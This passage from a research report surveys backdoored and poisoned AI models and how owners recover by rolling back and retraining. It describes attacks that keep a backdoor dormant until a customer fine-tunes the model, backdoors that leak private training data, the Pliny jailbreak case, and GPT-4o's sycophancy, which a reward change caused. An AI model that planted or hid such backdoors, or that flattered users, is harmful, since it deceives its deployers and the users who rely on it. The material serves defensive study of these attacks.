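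The averages don't show how much the three runs differed. In two of them, the pretrained model gave the command on fewer than 5% of requests, even with 32 attempts at each. In the third, it did so on 85%. A developer might therefore catch the backdoor at this stage, but only if they already knew the trigger and had some luck.

If the backdoor behaviour is rare before fine-tuning and common afterwards, the fine-tuning data looks like the source even when the pretrained model was already poisoned. The developer could replace that data, repeat the fine-tuning from the same pretrained model and get the backdoor back.

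Rolling back to an earlier pretraining checkpoint would help little. If 500,000 poisoned documents were spread evenly over a run of about 122,000 steps, each step would include about four, so even the first saved checkpoint would have been trained on some of them. With 2,500 documents, there would still be about one every 49 steps. The developer would have to find the poisoned documents, which look like ordinary technical writing, and restart training almost from the beginning.

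A customer's own fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model that leaked its private instructions when the input reached a certain length. After fine-tuning on clean data to sort news articles, the model still leaked them about 40% of the time. It sorted articles correctly 91.55% of the time, about as well as a model fine-tuned from a clean base.

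### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

In the pretraining experiments, the early model looked clean by accident. An attacker can also arrange this deliberately, as Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, showed with language models of up to 3 billion parameters. In their main experiments, fine-tuning takes the place of the trigger, and the bad behaviour then appears on ordinary prompts. (They also made a version that needs a keyword as well, which is a backdoor in the usual sense.)

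The attacker repeatedly does the following before publishing the model:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy briefly on a general public dataset, as a customer might.
2. Measure how far the copy is from showing the bad behaviour.
3. Adjust the original so that the next copy will show more of it, while keeping the original's own answers close to those of a clean model.

In symbols, the attacker minimises

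λ₁ · L_bad(F(W)) + λ₂ · L_bad(W + ε) + λ₃ · D(W, clean model)

F(W) denotes the weights after the practice fine-tuning, and L_bad is low when a model behaves badly. D measures how much the published model's answers differ from a clean model's, and the λs set the balance between the terms. The middle term adds random noise ε to the weights, which helps the attack work when customers train differently from the attacker.

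One attack altered a Llama model so that later fine-tuning would remove its safeguards. Before fine-tuning, the altered model complied with 3.1% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than the original's 4.4%. After fine-tuning on harmless data, it complied with 55.5% to 94.7%, depending on the dataset. The same fine-tuning also raised the original's rate, but only to between 11.0% and 42.7%. In another attack, models that almost never mentioned a certain brand before fine-tuning mentioned it in up to 65.3% of answers afterward.

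Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust to the customer's choices, which seems overstated. After full fine-tuning on medical questions, one model mentioned the brand in 43.6% of answers. This fell to 8.8% with a LoRA adapter, and to below 5% with any of the other learning rates they tried. Fine-tuning on general instructions didn't trigger the behaviour at all. However, an attacker who publishes a model for thousands of people to download doesn't need the attack to work on every copy.

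The attack is more reliable in image models. In *Dormant Backdoor* (AAAI 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues altered CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The trigger was a faint pattern added to a picture. Across five datasets, it worked less than 1% of the time before the customer's fine-tuning and more than 99% of the time afterwards. With other fine-tuning methods, including updating all the weights, it still worked at least 94% of the time.

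Seven backdoor detectors also failed to flag the altered CLIP models. When the researchers trained without the requirement to match a clean model's answers, the trigger worked 99% of the time even before fine-tuning, so hiding the backdoor depended on that requirement. No one has shown results this consistent in a language model, and a classifier is a much easier target because the attack only has to make it pick one wrong label.

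Customers could unknowingly defeat earlier attacks on image models. Latent Backdoor (2019) relied on the customer leaving part of the model frozen, and its success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the customer trained all the layers. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) got around this by implanting a working backdoor alongside the customer's likely task and then training the model to suppress the backdoor.

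A simplified example shows how training on clean data can bring back a suppressed backdoor. Suppose implanting the backdoor adds 6 to the model's score for the attacker's answer, and suppressing it subtracts 9. The total is −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 5% under the formula from the two-weight model. If later training on a customer's clean data removes 6 points of the suppression without strengthening the backdoor itself, the total becomes +3 and the probability rises to about 95%.

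On aerial photographs, Jin and colleagues' attack succeeded 0.01% of the time before fine-tuning and 87% afterwards. The first figure is less impressive given that the model couldn't yet do the task. Before fine-tuning, it labelled only 2% of ordinary photographs correctly, about what guessing among 45 categories would give. The attacker also has to anticipate the customer's task. When the attacker had prepared for house numbers but the customer fine-tuned on handwritten digits, success fell to 0.04%.

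### Why undoing the fine-tuning doesn't fix the model

Suppose the firm's January model is of this kind. It passes every test in January because it handles claims properly, including those that name the supplier. A scanner that searches for an active trigger finds nothing. The wrong approvals begin with the February version.

In August the firm goes back to the January model and the wrong approvals stop. The January model still contains the backdoor, even though the rollback looks like strong evidence that something was wrong with the February records. The firm downloaded the model to fine-tune it, and the next run will bring the backdoor back however carefully the firm chooses the data.

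Jin and colleagues saw the same thing when they tried to repair their models. Removing neurons that stayed inactive on clean images cut attack success from 87% to 20%, but accuracy also fell from about 93% to 62%. A defender would naturally fine-tune the model again to recover the lost accuracy, but doing so with clean data raised attack success to 48% while restoring accuracy to 92%.

Another repair method, MIMIC, trains a replacement model using a clean reference model. MIMIC brought attack success below 4%, but further fine-tuning raised it again, in one case to 47%. With a reference that was truly clean, repairing the fine-tuned model worked much better, and attack success rose only from 0.3% to 6.7%. Another tool, CLIP-Inspector, detected all five altered CLIP models and reduced attack success to about 2% while keeping 95% accuracy, but it works only on CLIP.

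A better test is to fine-tune the base model and then look for bad behaviour. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend this, and note that the behaviour appeared within a few hundred steps, so a trial run can be short. They also suggest trying to expose the behaviour with less compute by adding noise to the weights or storing them at lower precision.

The choice of data for the trial matters a great deal. *All-in-One* (2026) tested a Llama model altered by an attack that wasn't designed around fine-tuning. Training the model on Wikipedia text switched on a backdoor within 100 steps, with a success rate of 93%. Training it on coding examples produced a success rate of at most 14%, which fell to zero by step 400. A firm that used coding examples for its trial could easily have approved the model. It would do better to use the data and training method it plans to use for the real run.

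If the trial goes wrong, the firm can fine-tune a base model from another, trusted publisher on the same records. If only the version built on the January model shows the problem, the fault is probably in that model. Gloaguen and colleagues used such controls, and their unaltered models mentioned the brand in no more than 0.1% of answers after the same fine-tuning.

### Base models that leak fine-tuning data

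The maker of a base model can also use a backdoor to steal customers' private training data. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained models to respond to a secret instruction by repeating prompts from the models' own training data. After a customer fine-tunes such a model on private data, the same instruction makes it repeat prompts from that data. The maker only needs to be able to send messages to the customer's finished model.

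For the expenses firm, the prompts would be its employees' claims, with names, amounts and reasons for travel.

Zhang and colleagues tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 private examples. They recovered up to 76.3% of the prompts word for word in realistic conditions, and up to 94.9% when they knew the prompts' opening words and how many prompts began with each. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the same kind of request recovered 39.6% of the prompts with the backdoor and under 10% without it. The backdoor didn't lower scores on general tests.

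To measure partial leaks, they compared each output with the closest real prompt:

match = 2p / (x + r)

Here p is the number of tokens at the start of the real prompt and the output that are identical, and x and r are the lengths of the prompt and the output. If both are 20 tokens long and only the first 10 agree, the match is 50%.

More fine-tuning made the leak worse, because the model memorised the private data better. In one model, the average match rose from 10.5% after one pass through the data to 62.9% after ten. Adapters and lower-precision weights made little difference.

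Zhang and colleagues give too little attention to a simple defence, which is to leave the prompts out of the training loss. Supervised fine-tuning only needs to compute the loss on the answers, but some popular training software also computed it on the prompts by default, which is how the model memorised them. With the prompts left out, the average match fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, lower than for a model with no backdoor. This protects the prompts but not necessarily the answers, which the study didn't try to extract. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what a model can memorise, also stopped the leak, but accuracy on a maths test fell from 14.0% to 4.6% or less.

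Asking the model in plain words to repeat its training data isn't a reliable check. It worked when the secret instruction was an ordinary sentence, but not when the instruction was a string of nonsense.

Rolling back to the January model would stop further leaks, because that model has never seen the firm's claims, but the maker would keep whatever it had already copied. If the firm then fine-tunes the January model again in the same way, the new version will leak too.

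### What comparing checkpoints would show

How much a firm could learn by comparing checkpoints depends on whether it has one from before the tampering. The entries below are inferences from how each attack works, not results from tests of model diffing on these models.

| Attack | Fine-tuned model compared with its base | Base compared with a trusted original |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining text | Shows the clean later training, and may wrongly suggest that it caused the backdoor | Usually impossible, because no clean original exists |
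| Backdoor switched on by fine-tuning | May show the bad behaviour, but would point to the customer's data | Would show that someone changed the weights |
| Backdoor that leaks fine-tuning data | Shows the customer's own training | Would show a change, but perhaps not its purpose |

The useful comparison is with a trusted original. Gloaguen and colleagues started from well-known public models, as did Zhang and colleagues. If a stranger republished one of these altered models as the original, a hash check would reveal the change. The tampering would be harder to detect if the stranger openly called the model an improved version, because everyone would expect the weights to differ.

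In that case, the firm should compare the weights as well as the answers, because these attackers train the model to answer like a clean one, much as in the first disguise of the whale backdoor. A dormant backdoor might be harder to detect in the weights than that one was, because the weights don't yet produce the behaviour.

Neither kind of comparison helps if the maker tampered with the model before releasing any version of it, or if the base model inherited a hidden trait from another model's synthetic data. The firm would then need a clean model trained in the same way but without the poison. Hu and colleagues had one for each model size because they were running an experiment. Pretraining one 4-billion-parameter model took them four and a half days on 16 high-end chips, and a customer wouldn't have the maker's training data.

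## Experiments that restore earlier weights and retrain

An owner who has clean earlier weights can restore them and repeat the training without the poisoned data. This can take a lot of compute, though, and the owner may no longer have all the clean data, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. Some restore only part of the old model, while others use records saved during the original training to reduce the compute needed for the second run. Nearly all of these experiments used classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and most were far smaller than today's language models.

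### Mixing old and new weights

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, considered someone who has downloaded a fine-tuned model from a stranger and has only a few clean examples. This person can still get the clean base model from its publisher. Fine-mixing combines the two models and then fine-tunes the mixture on the clean examples:

W_mix = m · W_suspect + (1 − m) · W_base

For each weight, the method randomly either keeps the suspect model's value or restores the base model's. If a weight is 0.500 in the base model and 0.530 in the suspect one, the mixture gets one of those two values, not an average. In one test, the best results came from keeping about a fifth of the suspect weights and restoring the rest. The owner can choose this share without knowing the trigger, by raising it until the model is accurate enough on ordinary inputs.

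A second step deals with backdoors in the embedding layer. Training usually changes its entries for common words more than those for rare ones, so a large change to a rare word is suspicious:

suspicion = size of the change / log(max(f, 20))

Here f is how often the word appears in ordinary text. The method restores the original entries for the 200 highest-scoring words. In one model, the trigger word scored 0.44 and every other word scored below 0.1. When an attacker had altered only the trigger word's entry, the attack still worked 45% of the time after mixing alone, and 14% of the time after mixing plus this step.

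The tests used BERT, a small language model from Google, as a text classifier. The table compares Fine-mixing with restoring all of the base model's weights and then fine-tuning on the same clean examples. The review figures for Fine-mixing are averages over seven attacks that always worked before the repair. The other rows show results for one of the hardest attacks.

| Task | Clean examples | Accuracy after full return (%) | Accuracy after Fine-mixing (%) | Attack success after Fine-mixing (%) |
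|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 64 | 76.1 | 89.5 | 16.6 |
| Long film reviews | 64 | 69.5 | 91.6 | 17.9 |
| Product reviews | 64 | 82.6 | 93.6 | 12.0 |
| Spotting duplicate questions | 64 | 65.0 | 82.4 | 88.7 |
| Spotting duplicate questions | 512 | 77.2 | 80.3 | 37.8 |
| Matching questions to answers | 64 | 50.0 | 84.3 | 86.0 |
| Matching questions to answers | 512 | 75.2 | 80.3 | 21.9 |

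Fine-mixing did well on average against the attacks on reviews, while ordinary fine-tuning on 64 examples had almost no effect on them. Some of the attacks' remaining successes are probably ordinary mistakes, since the repaired models also misjudged 6% to 10% of reviews without a trigger. But one attack on the long film reviews still worked 66% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues present the larger clean datasets as a way to make Fine-mixing work on the harder tasks. The same figures are also a good argument for restoring all the earlier weights. With 512 examples, Fine-mixing was only three to five points more accurate than a full restoration, and it kept some of the attacker's weights. The expenses firm can train on its own past claims, so if it trusted its base model, it would have little reason to risk keeping any of those weights.

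### Resetting only some parts

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, used larger models, with 2 to 3 billion parameters, but still tested them on classification. They implanted several triggers in each model, then restored chosen parts to their original weights and retrained those parts on the same data without the poison.

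The experiments focused on the embedding layer and the MLP layers, which process each token separately after attention has combined information from different tokens. The table shows the average attack success rate across the triggers. The lowest rate to expect is about 20%, because unpoisoned phrases produced the attack's target output that often through the model's ordinary mistakes.

| Parts retrained | Share of Llama's weights (%) | Llama 3.2, 3B (%) | Qwen 2.5, 3B (%) | Gemma 2, 2B (%) |
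|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 98.5 |
| Whole model | 100 | 22.6 | 20.6 | 23.8 |
| Embedding and all MLP layers | 78 | 23.0 | 21.3 | 25.3 |
| All MLP layers | 66 | 26.8 | 23.8 | 26.8 |
| Earlier MLP layers | 49 | 34.5 | 31.9 | 30.5 |
| Later MLP layers | 49 | 49.3 | 56.4 | 35.8 |
| Embedding layer | 12 | 86.6 | 88.9 | 95.1 |

In Llama, the embedding layer differed most between the poisoned model and a clean one, but resetting it alone barely weakened the attack. An owner who compared two checkpoints and restored only the part that had changed most could therefore leave the backdoor largely intact.

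Sivapiromrat and colleagues found that models retrained on clean data did not recover properly unless their weights were reset first. They suspect that the poisoned training had left the weights in a position that further training couldn't easily get them out of. This is some of the most direct evidence that resetting the weights before retraining can achieve more than simply continuing to train on clean data.

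The method is less lightweight than they claim. The version that matched full retraining still updated 78% of Llama's weights. It may save a smaller share of computing time than of weights, because training the early layers still requires calculating gradients back through the later ones. The owner also needs the clean base model and a dataset with all the poison removed, which are enough to retrain the whole model.

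### Recovery in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model. Every client calculates an update from its own data, and the server combines the updates:

W_{t+1} = W_t − η · A(g₁, g₂, …, g_n)

Here g₁ to g_n are the clients' updates, and A is the rule for combining them, such as an average. A malicious client can send updates that implant a backdoor. By the time the server identifies the client, its updates may have been included in the shared model for hundreds of rounds.

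Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover* that it may be unclear when the attack began, so the server can't simply pick a clean earlier version. It can remove the malicious clients and start again from the initial model, but then every honest client has to repeat all its training. FedRecover reduces the clients' work by using the models and updates that the server saved during the original training.

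The server can't simply add up the old honest updates. When Cao and colleagues tried this, the resulting models did little better than guessing. Each client had calculated its updates for a model that the attackers had already changed, which is the same reason an owner can't subtract only the poisoned steps from a fine-tuning run. FedRecover therefore adjusts each old update to suit the new model:

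new update ≈ old update + H · (W_new − W_old)

H is an estimate of how the update changes as the weights change. Suppose a client's old update was 2 when a weight was 0.50, and the weight is now 0.40. If H is 5, the estimated new update is 2 + 5 × (−0.10) = 1.5.

Errors in these estimates build up, so the honest clients still do some real training. In the main tests, they trained in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last five rounds. They also trained whenever an estimate looked abnormally large. Over 2,000 rounds, the scheduled training is about 11% of a full run.

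In one test, 40 of 100 clients attacked a model that recognised handwritten digits, and the backdoor worked every time. FedRecover reduced attack success to 1% with 93% accuracy, the same as full retraining, and saved the clients 88% of their work. It also came close to full retraining in most tests where the server had missed some of the attackers.

Those savings apply only to the clients. The server has to store the history, which took up to 200 gigabytes in these experiments, and calculate the estimates. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) later found that a round of FedRecover took longer than a round of ordinary retraining. This matters for a firm that trains its model on its own machines, because it would have to do both the clients' work and the server's.

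### Choosing how far to go back

Jiang and colleagues developed Crab, a method that stores only part of the training history and usually restores a later model instead of the initial one. It keeps the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most and, within those rounds, the 70% of clients whose updates best matched the overall direction. This amounts to about 42% of the full history.

Once the server knows who the attackers are, Crab adds up their influence on each saved model and restores the latest one for which

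attackers' influence ≤ β × honest clients' influence

The main tests used β = 0.3, so the restored model could contain a fair amount of the attackers' work. The honest clients then continued training from that model, and the server used the saved history to set the size of each update.

Crab went back to between the fifth and seventh of 40 rounds when there were few attackers, and to the second or third when half the clients were malicious. Starting later therefore saved only a few rounds, and much of the rest of the saving came from replaying fewer of the rounds that followed.

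Raising β restores a later version of the model. Increasing it from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered accuracy slightly, from 81.3% to 80.5%. At 0.9, accuracy became unstable and fell noticeably, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to restoring a model that the attack had already compromised.

The Crab paper describes the recovery as certified because it proves a limit on how far Crab's model can be from a retrained one. However, both models in the proof start from the same restored weights, so the limit does not cover poison already in those weights, which is what an owner would most want to know about. The experiments are more reassuring, since attack success fell to around 10%. That is about the rate expected without a backdoor, because the attacker's target was the digit 0 and about a tenth of the test images were zeros.

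In both methods, the server keeps the clients' updates, which can reveal private data. *PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the central server and used secret sharing, which splits each update into pieces that are useless until enough clients combine them. The recovery otherwise resembles FedRecover's, with real training at the start, at the end and every 30 rounds.

The table compares results on handwritten digits. The researchers used different networks and attacks, so it can't rank the methods.

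| Method | Accuracy after recovery (%) | Accuracy after full retraining (%) | Saving compared with full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRecover | 93 | 93 | 88% of the clients' work |
| Crab | 88.1 | 93.3 | 54% of the time per round |
| PDLRecover | About 91 | About 93 | About a third of the total time |

Crab's saving shrank to 4% per round on a harder set of colour photographs. PDLRecover provides the weakest evidence of backdoor removal. Li and colleagues implanted backdoors but reported only accuracy and running time after recovery. A model can be 91% accurate and still respond to its trigger, so their results don't show that the backdoors were removed.

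### Planning for exact retraining

A developer can reduce the computation needed for a later rollback by organising the training data in advance. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) proposed a method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. For example, a developer might divide 100,000 examples into ten shards and train a separate model on each. Each model starts with a tenth of its shard, and the developer adds the rest a slice at a time, saving the weights before each addition. The finished system combines the ten models' answers.

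If a poisoned example turns up in the eighth slice of one shard, the developer restores that shard's model to its state before the slice and repeats the last three stages of training without the example. The other nine models were never trained on it. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) class this kind of limited retraining as exact unlearning in their survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*. The retraining removes the poison's influence completely once the developer has found all the poison.

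The method works best when the bad examples are close together. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that removing data from several shards at once takes a lot of time and computing power. If an attacker scattered 100 poisoned examples at random in the system above, each shard would contain about ten. A shard with ten would have a 65% chance of having at least one in its first slice, in which case the developer would have to retrain that shard's model from the beginning.

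The expenses firm's model history resembles a single shard with three slices, one for each dataset. The firm trained on the supplier's file in a separate stage in April, so it can restore the February version and repeat only the June training. If it had mixed all three datasets in one run, it would have to go back to January.

SISA suits classifiers, whose votes can be combined into a single label, better than language models. With ten language models, the owner would have to run all ten and reconcile their outputs at every token of an answer. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still used image classifiers.

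### When some of the poison remains

Even retraining from scratch fails if the owner overlooks enough poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) studies cases where the owner has found only a sample of the manipulated data. If γ is the share found, then

poisoned examples left = (1 − γ) × all poisoned examples

If the supplier's file contained 500 poisoned examples and the firm found 400, the remaining 100 would go into the new run. In the customer-service experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, 100 were enough for a 97% attack success rate. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, also warn that leftover poisoned examples put the trigger back into the retrained model. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) concludes that simple retraining is no longer the gold standard when some of the poisoned data has not been found, although it is when someone only wants their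 own data deleted.

The firm can avoid much of this problem by discarding the whole April file. It would lose some good examples but wouldn't have to identify every bad one. A model owner whose poisoned examples came from many sources doesn't have that option.

Approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished weights instead of retraining, might use the known poisoned examples to remove the effects of those not yet found. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* suggests that this may work if the known examples are representative of all the poison. That assumption could fail if an attacker planted two different backdoors and the owner found examples of only one. Schoepf and Foster improved an existing approximate method, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

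*MUBox* (2025) tested approximate unlearning methods on the generous assumption that the owner had found all the poisoned data, and their success still varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. In one image classifier, a method maintained the model's accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled examples but not when removing 5,000. An owner would therefore have to test for the backdoor again after unlearning, and such tests have limits.

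Better tracing would help both approaches. *Delta-Influence* (2024) tries to find the training examples responsible, starting from as few as one affected test case, and then retrains without them. The expenses firm has such a case, the claim its model wrongly approved.

### Applying these methods to large language models

The largest models in these recovery experiments had about 3 billion parameters and were performing classification tasks. None of the experiments restored a coding agent or chatbot to a checkpoint from a known date, repeated its legitimate training and checked whether the backdoor was gone. They also did not test the dormant backdoors described in the previous section, which retraining could reactivate.

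Scale is also a serious obstacle for the federated methods. For an 8-billion-parameter model, saving updates from 100 clients over 2,000 rounds, as in the FedRecover digit experiment, would take 3.2 petabytes at 16 gigabytes per update. Training small adapters instead would greatly reduce the storage needed, but these studies didn't test whether the estimates work for adapters.

A simpler option for a firm that fine-tunes a language model on its own servers is to keep its datasets separate, save a checkpoint before introducing each one, and retrain from the last checkpoint it trusts. Fine-tuning costs far less than pretraining, so the firm may not need a shortcut around retraining.

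## Recorded incidents and official recovery guidance

Almost everything known about backdoored language models comes from researchers who planted the backdoors themselves. There seems to be no public account of an owner who found a deliberate backdoor in a deployed language model and restored an earlier version to remove it. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. As Banerjee notes about sabotage between states, victims are reluctant to publicise it, and nobody hears about the most successful operations.

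The best-known possible backdoor incident involves a jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator. OpenAI's 2025 rollback of a ChatGPT update is better documented, but it didn't involve an attacker. The closest comparison for recovering from an attack comes from ordinary software.

### The Pliny case

Pliny the Liberator publishes jailbreaks on the social network X and in a GitHub collection that covered more than 25 models. Figueroa and Pliny (2025) reported in *Poison in the Pipeline* that a prompt mentioning Pliny by name had made DeepSeek's R1 model drop its safety rules, even though the prompt didn't rely on live internet access. They concluded that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the GitHub collection.

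They infer this from the fact that the prompt worked. They give no success rate and no statement from DeepSeek, and they list Figueroa's own post on X as confirmation. The prompt also explicitly asked the model to imitate Pliny's earlier jailbreaks, so R1 may just have been following that instruction. They don't report trying the same prompt with an invented name, which would have been an easy check.

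Pliny's text quite plausibly reached the training data of some models. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the page for a podcast interview with Pliny, mentions that a decorative line from his prompts now appears unprompted in WhatsApp messages. That is only an anecdote, and a model can pick up a decorative line without losing its safeguards.

Later accounts disagree about which model was affected and whether Pliny meant to do it:

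| Account | Model | How the text reached the model | Deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator | DeepSeek R1 | Training on public GitHub files | Presented as an attack, but with no statement that Pliny meant to poison R1 |
| Banerjee and Aarne | DeepSeek R1 | Training on public GitHub files | Yes |
| Banerjee | Grok 4 | Training on posts from X | No |

R1 and Grok 4 are probably separate cases, because Figueroa and Pliny published their account in February 2025 and xAI didn't release Grok 4 until that July. The Grok case is harder to assess because Banerjee describes it in a few sentences and gives no test results.

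Banerjee's essay seems closer to the evidence on intent than the report with Aarne. The report cites a post in which Figueroa and Pliny explain how someone could plant such text, but they never say that Pliny published the collection for that purpose. In the essay, Banerjee reports knowing of no evidence that Pliny has been secretly poisoning public code. If the effect was accidental, it wasn't strictly a backdoor, though it would have worked much like one.

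In a third case, involving Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, Pliny did claim to have planted text. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the model found the text through its search tool. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks therefore classed the case as indirect prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions in material it reads. He said it would become data poisoning only if a model were trained on the planted text.

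A rollback could help only if the text is in the model's weights. If the model found the text by searching, an earlier version with the same search tool could find it too, so the owner would do better to block the page. If DeepSeek did train R1 on the collection, the company would have to roll back to a version from before that training.

Banerjee is also sceptical about another widely cited example, Russia's Pravda network of about 150 websites, which has published millions of articles aimed at AI companies' web crawlers. Banerjee found no good evidence that the articles had reached training data and changed a model's behaviour. In a preliminary study, 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, and the few references to Pravda sites appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions with little reliable coverage.

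### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff could see by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed its system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday they started restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

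OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had looked beneficial separately but caused trouble together. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in reinforcement learning. This weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In simplified form:

total reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × user rating

In an invented example, an honest answer gets a main score of 0.8 and a user rating of 0.5, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the total is a weighted average of the two scores, training starts to favour the flattering answer once the user rating's weight, w, exceeds one third. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights. Changes to how the model used memory and more recent data may also have contributed.

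Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

The rollback was straightforward because OpenAI knew which version to restore. People had been using the previous version until that week, and no attacker had had the chance to tamper with it. The fault also showed up in ordinary conversations, so users noticed it quickly and OpenAI could tell whether the rollback had fixed it.

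OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so they restored an older version that they considered better but had not shown to be free of the problem. Choosing a version on that basis is reasonable for flattery, but inadequate for a backdoor that everyday use doesn't reveal.

Restoring the old version also did not remove the cause, since training again with the same rewards could have produced the same result. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it was changing how it used feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later said it was adding tests for sycophancy and would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release.

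### Two intrusions at Durable Task

Durable Task is Microsoft software for managing long, multi-step jobs. On 19 May 2026, an attacker uploaded three malicious versions of its Python package to PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python packages. Kurmi (2026), in *Microsoft's durabletask PyPI Package Compromised in Supply Chain Attack*, reported that the package was downloaded more than 400,000 times a month. Microsoft withdrew the three versions less than two hours after the first upload.

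*durabletask*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, traced the attack back to a contributor's GitHub account that the attacker had taken over in an earlier campaign. That afternoon, the attacker used the account to copy the project's stored secrets, which apparently included the token needed to publish on PyPI. Withdrawing the bad packages therefore dealt only with the last step of the attack.

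Kurmi recommended restoring version 1.4.0, released on 8 April. The choice was easy because anyone comparing it with the first bad version could see the 14 added lines of code. Kurmi also warned users that uninstalling the package was not enough. The added code downloaded a separate program that stole passwords and cloud keys and set itself to run whenever the machine started. Going back to 1.4.0 would not remove that program or recover the keys.

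If the expenses firm's training server had loaded the bad package, the thief might have obtained the keys to the firm's checkpoint storage. The thief could then have altered the February checkpoint in late May, even if it was still genuine in April. The firm would need to replace the keys and check the file against a hash stored elsewhere before restoring it.

The second intrusion came 17 days after the first. On 5 June, someone added five files to Durable Task's source code on GitHub. The files would run a program that steals passwords and keys when a developer opened the project in one of several coding tools, including Claude Code. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, attributed the change to the same contributor account and offered three possible explanations:

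- Microsoft or the contributor hadn't replaced all the stolen credentials after May.
- The contributor's machine had become infected again.
- The attacker had used somebody else's credentials and faked the contributor's name.

Because of the last possibility, even the link to the same account isn't certain. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) reports that the software company Cloudsmith favoured the first explanation, and OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* also found it plausible, though neither company had proof. If correct, that explanation offers the most useful lesson for a model owner, since an attacker who still has access can tamper with the restored version.

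The attacker had also backdated the change to March 2020 and described it as a small code improvement. A firm that relied on its checkpoints' dates could be fooled in the same way.

GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft projects within two minutes that day. Expert Insights reported that the worm had compromised all of them, but Kurmi's analysis shows a malicious change in only one. Microsoft told Expert Insights that it had removed some projects while it investigated and had restored them all after a review. One of the disabled projects was a tool that other companies used to release their software, so the shutdown stopped their automated releases from working.

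### Malicious packages with valid signatures

One sign of the May attack was that the bad packages had no matching release in Microsoft's GitHub project, because the attacker had bypassed its normal build process. Kurmi noted that PyPI's Trusted Publishing feature, which lets a project publish through its build process without a long-lived token, would have prevented this.

It would not have prevented the related attack on Red Hat, a business software company, at the start of June. Microsoft (2026) found malicious code in more than 90 versions of 32 Red Hat packages. The attackers had got into the build process and published through a system of the same general kind, so the packages had authentic provenance signatures. These signatures are meant to show where a package came from and how it was built, and they correctly identified Red Hat's build process, which the attackers were using.

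A signed checkpoint has the same weakness, because an attacker who controls the expenses firm's training system can use it to sign a poisoned model. The firm would also need records of who could change the training system, and when.

Those records may have to cover the weeks before an attack. According to CybelAngel's *Miasma Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the credentials used to publish the Red Hat packages had been in logs of stolen data for nearly seven weeks before the attack. Nothing suggests that the attackers altered any packages during that time, but an investigator would have to check that period before trusting a version from the day before the first known bad one.

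### What the guidance says about restoring a good version

Official advice on recovery mostly assumes that the owner can identify a clean version. NIST's advice to check backups before restoring them works well when the sign of compromise is 14 lines of strange code. NIST also counts retraining from a checkpoint as an exact way to remove particular records, but this helps only if the owner can find a checkpoint from before the model was trained on them.

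The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man has written guidance specifically for systems built on language models. It advises organisations to "restore from known good state" if an incident has affected the integrity of their data, then switch features back on gradually. The guidance doesn't explain how to recognise a good state. None of the incident types it lists closely matches a backdoor in a model's weights. The nearest is a supply chain problem, for which it recommends disabling the suspicious plugin, tool or platform and replacing any keys it could have accessed.

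The centre's advice on record-keeping is more useful here. It recommends logging prompts, retrieved documents, the model's actions through tools and every change of model version. With these records, the expenses firm could find the first wrongly approved claim and see which version had approved it. If full prompts are too sensitive to store, the centre suggests keeping redacted copies, or only a hash with the time, user and model. The firm would want more than a hash, because it can't rerun a claim from one.

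Microsoft, in its own account of responding to AI incidents, describes three stages:

1. Within the first hour, reduce the harm by blocking known bad inputs, adding filters or restricting access.
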